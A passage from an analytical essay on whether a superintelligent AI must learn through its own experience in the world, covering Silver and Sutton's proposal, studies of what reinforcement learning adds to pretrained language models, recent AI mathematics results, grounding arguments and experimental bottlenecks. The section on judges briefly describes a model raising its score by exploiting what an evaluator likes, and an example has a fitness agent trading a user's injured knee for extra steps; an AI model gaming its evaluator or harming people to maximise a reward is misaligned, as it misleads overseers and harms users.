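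The second step concerns feedback. Developers often train language models on ratings from human experts, who judge an answer before anyone has tried it out. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits how well a system can perform, because the system can't discover a strategy that its judges underrate. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, looked like a mistake to professional commentators. A system rewarded for moves that professionals liked would have learned to avoid it.

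Their remedy is a grounded reward, which measures what an action caused. People can still supply this reward, for example by baking a cake and reporting that it was delicious. An expert who rates the recipe only by reading it is prejudging the result.

Silver and Sutton conclude that future agents will differ from chatbots in four ways. They will live in long streams of experience and carry what they learn from one month to the next, as a health assistant might when tracking a user's sleep and diet. They will act for themselves by running code, pointing telescopes or controlling laboratory arms. Their rewards will come from the environment. They will plan with a world model, which might predict how joining a gym would affect a user's heart rate and then be updated with the real readings.

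The essay's best argument that a system must learn from its own experience is historical. A system that imitated human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Each advance required people to test their assumptions against the world. This is a good reason to think that someone has to do the testing, but not that the system itself has to. The arguments about data and judges don't fully support the conclusion either. They show that a system needs a check that doesn't depend on human opinion, but such a check can run on an isolated computer.

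### One number for everything

If agents pursue signals from the environment, users need some way to direct them. Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme. At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to increase a single number, which a neural network calculates from measurements. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the system adjusts the network according to how satisfied the user says they are, so a small amount of human feedback can direct a large amount of autonomous learning. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network could give sleep more weight.

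The scheme draws on a hypothesis from *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. As Sutton quotes it in his lecture slides, intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A simple goal in a complicated environment requires many abilities. In one of the paper's examples, a squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from finding them.

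The main published objection is to using a single number as the reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligent beings often have several goals that they can't sensibly add together, and that a system should keep a separate score for each. A fitness agent that maximises one total might accept an injured knee in exchange for enough extra steps. They consider a single reward too dangerous for a general AI, even if it could produce intelligent behaviour in particular cases.

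Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that an ASI must be an agent. It would mean that maximising reward is enough for an agent to become superintelligent, but other kinds of system might become superintelligent too.

### How far imitation goes in board games

Chess provides a direct test of whether a model trained only by imitation can outplay the people it imitates. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, the level of a weak club player at best. The model played at about 1,500, higher than any of those players, without learning from its own games. Different players make different mistakes, so always choosing the most likely move amounts to taking a majority vote, which cancels many of the mistakes. But this advantage disappeared when the training games included players rated up to 1,500, and a majority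 vote can't produce a good move that none of the players would consider.

Go programs surpassed the best human players by learning from games against themselves. The first AlphaGo learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved through self-play, and beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from self-play, without any human games. DeepMind reported in 2017 that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

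That score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. DeepMind therefore trained the same kind of network on human games alone. This network predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. Because the two systems shared a design, this comparison is about the cleanest evidence there is for the second premise.

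### Why language models start from human text

Go suits this method because every game has a winner, so even two players who move at random produce a win and a loss to learn from. But a random string of letters will practically never be a correct proof, so a system learning to write proofs from nothing would have almost no chance of earning its first reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) gives this as the reason RL on language models always begins with a pretrained model.

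AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is Silver and Sutton's leading example of the mixture. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then generated another 100 million by attempting proofs in Lean and learning from those that passed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together reached silver-medal standard. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess.

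In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL to ordinary written reasoning. It rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers and for following a format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Simple rules checked the answers by comparing them with known solutions or by running code. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored more than 70% on a difficult American mathematics contest, up from 15.6% before this training.

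R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek began with supervised training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and did more supervised training between two rounds of RL. So it is misleading to say that R1 learned to reason without human data. Even R1-Zero had been trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning before RL began.

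### Does RL add ability or only reliability?

This leaves open where the skill came from. The model may have learned something new during RL, or it may have learned to solve the problems occasionally during pretraining, with RL making it do so consistently. In the latter case, the skill would have come from human text, which would undermine the second premise.

Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts is

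$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model, which has only been pretrained, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of solving each one is $1-0.95^{128}\approx 0.999$, while the trained model still solves only the first.

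*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RL on mathematics. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

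Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning by hand to check whether its correct answers were lucky guesses. Of the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school problems, 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. Unlike RL, training on a stronger model's solutions did enable a model to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time drew out what base models could already do. They left open the possibility that RL could do more, and suggested longer training and interaction with an environment as ways forward.

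There is now some evidence for both suggestions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL, a longer training method, kept extending what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but its gains levelled off on others.

Researchers directly disagree about whether training through interaction with an environment expands what a model can do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts, the starting model could solve 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained version 81. A version trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200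 training problems solved 73.

Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of ability, but the comparison with the starting model is weak evidence for that. RL gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, RL would have done at least that well about 11% of the time. The comparison with imitation is stronger. The RL version solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't, while the imitator solved only one that the RL version couldn't, a result that would happen by chance about 1% of the time. So this experiment is better evidence that practice beats imitation than that practice lets the model do something it couldn't do before.

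*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with the versions their developers released after further training, using three sets of tasks that involve using tools over several turns. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, further training reduced how much the model gained from extra attempts, up to 128. The most extreme case was Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, on a simulated shopping site. The released version solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base model solved none that consistently. But the released version failed 44% of the tasks on all 128 attempts, compared with 12.4% for the base model.

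The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhai and colleagues started from a model that had already had the kind of further training Oh and colleagues were studying, so the model may have had less variety to lose. Oh and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of RL, because the developers' training recipes mix it with other methods and aren't fully public. They also switched off the released models' extended reasoning, where one would expect RL to have helped most.

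Shen and colleagues had more control over what their models had seen. They trained small language models on human chess games, showed them examples of reasoning and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong ones. As a result, larger models improved when given one attempt at a puzzle but hardly at all when given 16.

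### When trial and error has nothing to reward

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) best explains why the experiments disagree, though no 2026 result settles the dispute for every model. The effect of RL depends on whether the starting model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out the individual steps. If it can do both, RL makes success more frequent. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them correctly, RL can teach it the combination, as long as it occasionally succeeds during training. A model that lacks some of the steps needs to learn them first.

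Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution and so never received a reward. This is unsurprising, since a model that chooses blindly among ten familiar moves at each step of a ten-step solution will succeed, on average, once in ten billion attempts. After a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the steps, RL produced large gains.

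Theory supports the same conclusion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a common family of RL methods cannot make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. Strictly, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, but a probability of one in ten billion is effectively zero in practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) advocates one remedy, a curriculum that starts with easier problems and works up to harder ones.

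Ability and reliability are also hard to separate on long problems. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the proof with probability $10^{-50}$, so no realistic number of attempts would help. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the proof about 8% of the time. The same improvement is a gain in reliability when measured on single steps and a new ability when measured on whole proofs.

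So the work on repeated attempts weakens the second premise less than it first appears to. A base model that succeeds once in 128 attempts is useful only if something can identify the success. When a proof checker does this, the system is also using trial and error, even though it doesn't learn from the result. The experiments do refute the idea that experience replaces human data, because human text made the first successes possible in every language model discussed here.

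### How AI came to prove new theorems

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI can't get beyond its human data. The clearest statements about training, however, concern OpenAI's earlier systems. In July 2025 an experimental model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes a general-purpose reasoning model that built on advances in reinforcement learning and worked in text alone, without tools or internet access. An OpenAI researcher quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) said it had received "very little IMO-specific work".

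In May 2026 another OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this too was a general-purpose model, with no special training in mathematics or machinery for searching through proofs. OpenAI followed it with ten more results in the summer, for less than $2,000 each. On August 1, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success (Willison, 2026).

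Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given it about 4,000, mostly with one prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems, which were worth a mathematician's time. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, and the model did nearly all the rest of the work.

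The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, involved much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and announced the proof on November 20. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

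*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him and made dozens of contributions that amazed him. One was the length of a chain of mathematical transformations central to the argument. The letter's timeline of advances runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts.

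These results show that AI can produce mathematics nobody had written down, so in this field it isn't limited to what humans already know. They don't show how much RL contributed. To find out, one would have to give the same 4,000 problems to the same model without its RL training, allow it unlimited attempts, and check them all. If it also made progress on about 372, pretraining and a checker would be enough to produce these results. It would probably make progress on far fewer, given how much RL improved R1-Zero and similar models, but that is a guess.

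### Learning by trial and error without living in the world

Even if RL was necessary for these results, it wouldn't follow that a superhuman mathematician has to live and act in the world as Silver and Sutton envisage.

AlphaGo Zero's entire experience took place on a simulated board. AlphaProof's took place in Lean, which needs no internet connection, and R1-Zero's consisted of writing answers for a program to mark. All three were agents in the thin sense that covers anything with an output, and they learned from the results of their own actions. None pursued a project in the outside world for months, bought equipment or measured anything physical. Of Silver and Sutton's four features, they had grounded rewards but very little of the long streams or real-world action.

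A system trained by trial and error doesn't have to be used to act in the world afterwards. A developer could train a model on a hundred million proof attempts, freeze it and use it only to answer questions. For its users' purposes, the result would be an oracle. Seen from the outside, OpenAI's October model came close to this, because it took in a problem and produced a manuscript.

RL researchers call any learner an "agent", which makes it easy to confuse how a system was trained with what it does afterwards. Forecasters should therefore ask separately whether developers will use RL in training the first ASI and whether that ASI will act autonomously in the world. This evidence supports a very high probability for the first, but a forecast about the second needs other evidence.

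### The researchers betting on lifelong experience

Silver and Sutton have both founded companies on the stronger claim. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, which would extend AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to every subject.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their starting point, which they call the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, whatever a system has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating as its circumstances change, so a model that stops learning after release will fall behind. Sutton and Javed regard synthetic data as "a big mistake", presumably because a simulator small enough to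 run is too small to stand in for the world. They want to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning without losing what it already knows.

The hypothesis is plausible for a robot in a busy city or a trader in a market. It is less relevant to mathematics, where a theorem proved today will still be true next year. It also implies only that a system needs fresh information, which the system can get without acting, as the navigation app does. Sutton and Javed must also show that an observer's updates would be too slow or too poor. The best evidence for this so far is the passive Atari player that got worse while watching someone else play.

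*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) proposes a requirement that is easier to defend. It calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. Output is novel if later products become harder for the observer to predict from a fixed stock of past ones, and learnable if studying more of the past makes the next product easier to predict. A screen of random static is always unpredictable, but it isn't learnable because nobody gets better at predicting it. A finished textbook isn't novel in this sense, since a reader eventually knows all of it.

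AlphaGo meets the definition within Go, because its moves surprised experts, who then learned from them. Hughes and colleagues think a model trained once on a fixed set of text doesn't, because an observer could in principle learn everything it has to offer. If they are right, an ASI has to keep producing discoveries that people can follow. That is a substantial demand, but the definition doesn't mention bodies, autonomy or the physical world, so a sealed computer that kept publishing surprising and instructive theorems would meet it.

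### Fields without an automatic check

The most common mistake with this evidence is to generalize from fields that have an automatic check to fields that don't. The rules of Go determine the winner, Lean checks mathematical proofs, and tests check programs. No comparable check can determine within a second whether an essay is wise, a merger will succeed or a treaty will hold.

The mathematical results have set off this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of caution about AI, wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test". His claim covers only skills that have such a test. Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and struggle to plan a wedding.

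There is some evidence of transfer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites controlled experiments in which RL on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised training did. But search training did not improve the mathematics of Zhai and colleagues' model, which solved 84 of 100 problems both before and after. Neither finding shows whether superhuman skill transfers, since the models were nowhere near superhuman.

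Developers can replace the missing check with a judge, either a person or another model. DeepSeek did something like this in the last stage of training R1, using RL to align the model with human preferences. But this brings back the problem that Silver and Sutton wanted to solve, because the system learns to satisfy the judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* concludes that as a reward becomes less independent of the model being trained, measured gains depend more on regularities in the evaluator that the model can exploit. An essay-writing system's score might then rise because its essays are better, or only because it has learned what the judge likes.

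Waiting for real results avoids this problem but takes time. AlphaProof generated 100 million proofs in training. A system that learned from day-long laboratory experiments would need about 274,000 years to collect as many results, or 274 years with a thousand laboratories in parallel. Such a system would have to learn far more from each attempt than AlphaProof did, or do most of its practice in a simulation accurate enough to replace the laboratory.

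## Testing which problems need contact with the physical world

The modest form of the third premise is that some questions can only be answered by observing the physical world. Learning from laboratory experiments is slow because the experiments take time to run. A bolder form, which predates language models, holds that a system with no contact with the world can't understand anything.

### The dictionary, the drinks cans and the octopus

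The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic argument in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). A computer program handles symbols by their shape, using rules that ignore what the symbols stand for. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each word defined only by more Chinese words. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols, and he proposed the senses. He didn't require this of every word, because someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

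In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued from evolution that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. Life took more than three billion years to produce animals that move around and perceive well, but writing is less than 5,000 years old and expert knowledge only a few hundred. Brooks therefore wanted engineers to start with simple but complete creatures in the real world and add abilities layer by layer. One robot from his laboratory wandered through offices collecting drinks cans without needing a detailed internal map, because it could always look again.

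In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other. Small talk goes well because it follows familiar patterns. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks against it. The octopus doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to, so it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

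Language models have proved some of these arguments' predictions wrong. In 2020, Bender and Koller reported that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that any pure language model would fail too. GPT-3, released the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Any current chatbot also gives sensible advice about bears. Language models were proving theorems before robots could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, so Brooks was wrong about the order of development, but this also supports his view that perception and movement are harder than they look. Harnad's argument is harder to test because it concerns meaning. But Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that they could read the approximate locations of cities from the internal activity of language models, so text had given the models something like a map.

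A fair reply to Bender and Koller is that their octopus overheard two people, while a language model has read many accounts of bear attacks. Developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. It may still be an open question whether such a model really understands what a bear is, but a forecaster doesn't need to settle it, because an ASI that gave superhuman answers without "real" understanding would be just as important.

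These writers all underestimated how much contact with the world people had already put into writing. A language model learns from the experience of everyone who measured a coastline or burned a cake and wrote about it, but it can't get the result of a measurement that nobody has made from their accounts.

### Grounding without a body

If a system can get grounding from text, a body isn't the only source of it. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend a general version of this point. They define intelligence by four properties, chosen so that a system with all four would satisfy five established definitions, including Legg and Hutter's:

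- Motivation is a way of ranking situations as better or worse for some goal.
- Predictive ability is the ability to anticipate what comes next.
- Understanding of causality is knowing which changes bring about which others.
- Learning from experience is changing oneself or one's tools in the light of past results, in pursuit of a goal.

Ma and Narayanan think that prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from its statistics. The other three properties need grounding, since symbols alone can't make one outcome better than another or show what an action caused. But none of them needs a body, because a program can get goals and feedback in a purely digital environment, as AlphaGo Zero did.

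Their own example is a language model that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It sells code fixes, compares how much each line of work earns, and expands the best one. A cooperative human transfers money and gets past websites' bot checks, but contributes no ideas.

The conclusion about bodies is convincing, because a single bodiless system with all four properties would establish it, and game-playing programs already come close. The definition is less useful for judging superintelligence. It sets no minimum for any property, so we can't use it to work out how much grounding an ASI would need. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat has a little of all four properties, while a model that proved a famous conjecture but could no longer learn from its results would arguably lack one.

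Ma and Narayanan also hold that a system has to interact with something to understand causes. Lampinen and colleagues' learner complicates this claim because it learned how to experiment from recordings, although it still had to intervene during the test. Ma and Narayanan count human ratings as grounding, which makes their requirement much easier to meet than Silver and Sutton's.

One objection to bodiless intelligence is that the physical world is too rich to fit into digital signals. Ma and Narayanan reply that, by the sampling theorem, a recording can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if it takes more than two samples per cycle of the signal's highest frequency. Human hearing ends at about 20,000 cycles per second, so a CD's 44,100 samples per second are enough. This shows that a digital system could receive what a potter's hands feel, but only if someone put sensors on the potter.

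They concede two points to the other side. They expect AI to become intelligent first through embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is so hard to build, and they grant that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. The success of language models since 2020 counts against the first concession. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a result that bears on the second. V-JEPA 2, a video model, learned from more than a million hours of video and then needed fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan movements for robot arms in two laboratories.

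### Could a model trained on old books discover new physics?

A model that gets its grounding from human writing may also inherit the limits of human concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis formulated by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People turned raw experience into concepts such as force and wrote about the world in those terms, and a model trained on that writing learns the concepts already formed. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because that requires an experiencing agent to connect physical reality with symbols. If he is right, a model could recombine human ideas faster than people can but still be unable to discover new basic concepts.

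Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, where the text contains only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That is surely right, but the model in the example would lack two centuries of measurements as well as modern concepts. A brilliant person confined to the same library would also fail. A fairer test would be to give the model the observations Newton had and ask it to take his next step.

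The same report gives reasons to doubt that the barrier would prevent ASI. Even if each system stayed near human level, a very large number of fast systems working together might still far exceed us. Developers might also remove the barrier by training systems through interaction. The report also cites programs such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to search for algorithms and have found mathematical constructions beyond their training data.

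Chess provides more direct evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) searched AlphaZero, which had learned only from self-play, for ideas missing from human games. They showed examples to four top grandmasters, who all then did better on test positions that used those ideas. AlphaZero had therefore formed concepts that experts could learn, even though it had no body and had not studied human games. Lerchner could reply that people had already supplied the board and the rules, and that in physics neither is given in advance.

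Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test in physics: train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have built models of roughly this kind. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the most relevant attempt. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, producing plausible physics for the period without following up its better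 ideas.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931. When given example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, their historical models wrote a few correct new ones. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. All the correct programs were either single lines or small changes to an example. This is some evidence that a model can apply an old idea, the inverse of an operation, in an unfamiliar notation, which is much less than forming a new concept.

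The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) has the cut-off closest to Hassabis's date. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tested its language ability and checked whether its answers included information from after the cut-off. The second check is necessary before anyone can trust a claimed discovery. Later information is hard to keep out, and Levine and colleagues found that their 1930 model contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

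The failures so far are weak evidence for an abstraction barrier. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly sixty times as many as Levine and colleagues used, and nobody would expect even that model to produce a revolution in physics. The historical models also lack the long RL training on reasoning problems that preceded AI's mathematical discoveries. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion historical tokens, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. That may make the test fairer, but there is probably too little old text to run it at the scale of today's best models.

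### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that scale isn't the problem. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, from induction and abduction. Induction finds a rule in many cases. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, as when someone finds the kitchen window open and flour on the floor and suspects the cat. Zahavy accepts that language models do the first two well. He thinks a modern one could plausibly have derived general relativity's consequences from Einstein's starting assumptions, but denies that it could have found those assumptions.

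Zahavy argues that Einstein had very little data to generalise from. Newton's theory worked very well, and the only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Experiments had shown that objects of different mass fall alike, to within about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory already allowed for that. Einstein made progress by imagining what an observer would feel while falling or accelerating. Zahavy concludes that AI needs physically consistent world models to run such simulations.

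Einstein's example does little to show that an ASI must act in the world. His decisive experiments were thought experiments. Astronomers had already measured Mercury's orbit, and Arthur Eddington and his colleagues confirmed the bending of starlight by photographing the 1919 eclipse. Einstein published a theory and other people tested it, much as they would with an oracle. He did have a body and knew what it is like to fall, but a good simulation might supply that experience.

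张 reports an experiment that is more worrying for models that only observe. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model predicted the orbits accurately without learning the single simple rule behind them. When the researchers tried to recover the law of gravity from the model, they got a different wrong law for each system.

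But another method succeeded with passive data. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on thirty years of positions for the Sun, planets and large moons, then searched for a short formula that reproduced its behaviour. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation, though they had built Newton's laws of motion into the system. Still, the two results together suggest that Mullainathan's model lacked a preference for simple explanations, which control of a telescope wouldn't have supplied.

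The sociologist Collins gives a different explanation in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where the rules are fixed or someone has cleaned the data. BACON, a program from the 1980s, "rediscovered" Kepler's laws of planetary motion from data that already fitted them. But in frontier science, people have to agree on what counts as data and what is noise, and they invent new language together while doing so. If Collins is right, an ASI would have to take part in a scientific community. Much of that is conversation, which an oracle could manage, but Collins would probably say that taking part also requires time in the laboratory.

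Mathematics has produced at least a partial counterexample. Mullainathan, who is not enthusiastic about current models as scientists, called the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a genuine conceptual advance. He says the model introduced small new abstractions while combining ideas already in the literature. So models can form some new concepts, but we don't know whether they can form ones as large as curved spacetime.

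### How much time does faster thinking save?

Even an AI that produces the right hypothesis would face Genewein and colleagues' "Embodied Bottleneck", because chemical reactions, construction and illness do not speed up when the AI thinks faster.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described the effect in 1967 for programs that run partly on many processors at once. His law applies to any job in which only one part gets faster:

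$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is the speedup of the whole job. Take a discovery that needs 9 months of thinking and then 36 months of trials. Thinking makes up 9 of the 45 months, so $p = 0.2$. If the AI thinks ten times faster, the job takes 36.9 months, a speedup of 1.22. If it thinks infinitely fast, the job still takes 36 months, and the speedup is

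$$S = \frac{1}{0.8} = 1.25$$

So almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to naming a drug candidate, which it announced in February 2021. In September 2026 it announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

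That makes ten or eleven years in total. If the first 18 months had taken no time, the process would have been about 1.17 times as fast. Even this overstates the gain from faster thinking, since chemists spent part of those months making and testing molecules.

Some of the remaining time, however, goes on raising money, recruiting patients and waiting for regulators, and institutions could shorten it. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. The trials were short because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped stages that they usually run one after another, and so many people were catching the virus that differences between the groups appeared quickly. Trials of a treatment for lung scarring can't be shortened in that last way when the disease progresses slowly.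 A forecaster should therefore divide the "trial" part of any estimate into waiting that institutions could shorten and waiting that the disease imposes.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single discovery can be made, but people sometimes misread it as a limit on the number of discoveries. If a thousand laboratories each started a 36-month trial at the same time, the results would still take three years, but all thousand trials would finish together.

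### Better experiments and simulations

The calculation assumed that the AI thinks faster but chooses the same trials, whereas a better thinker would choose different ones. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If a company tried candidates one after another, each taking the full 45 months, it would wait 450 months on average for a success. If the AI chose so well that half succeeded, the wait would fall to 90 months, or to 72 if its thinking were also instantaneous. That is a speedup of 6.25 times, compared with 1.25 from instantaneous thinking alone. The example exaggerates the time saved, because companies test candidates in parallel and drop many failures early, so much of the benefit would be lower cost, but it shows that better judgement can matter far more than faster thinking.

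Experiments can also run in parallel. In the valve example, finding the cut-off to within 0.001 took ten days at one test a day, because each test depended on the previous result. A laboratory with 999 valves could test evenly spaced pressures at once and finish in one day. With 31 valves it would need two days, because each round of 31 tests divides the remaining interval into 32 parts, and $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$. More equipment can therefore partly substitute for time, but not for every problem. Giving a drug to more patients for a month won't show what it does after five years.

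Simulation goes further by removing the need for some measurements. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts in minutes the shapes of many proteins that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned from around 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over about half a century. Its success shows how far a system can extend a large archive of existing measurements, and most questions about a new drug's side effects have no such archive.

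Genewein and colleagues give weather and unfamiliar organisms as examples of things that nobody can simulate precisely enough for long. In weather, the trouble is that small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Making the initial measurements ten times more accurate then extends a useful forecast by

$$2 \times \log_2 10 \approx 6.6 \text{ days}$$

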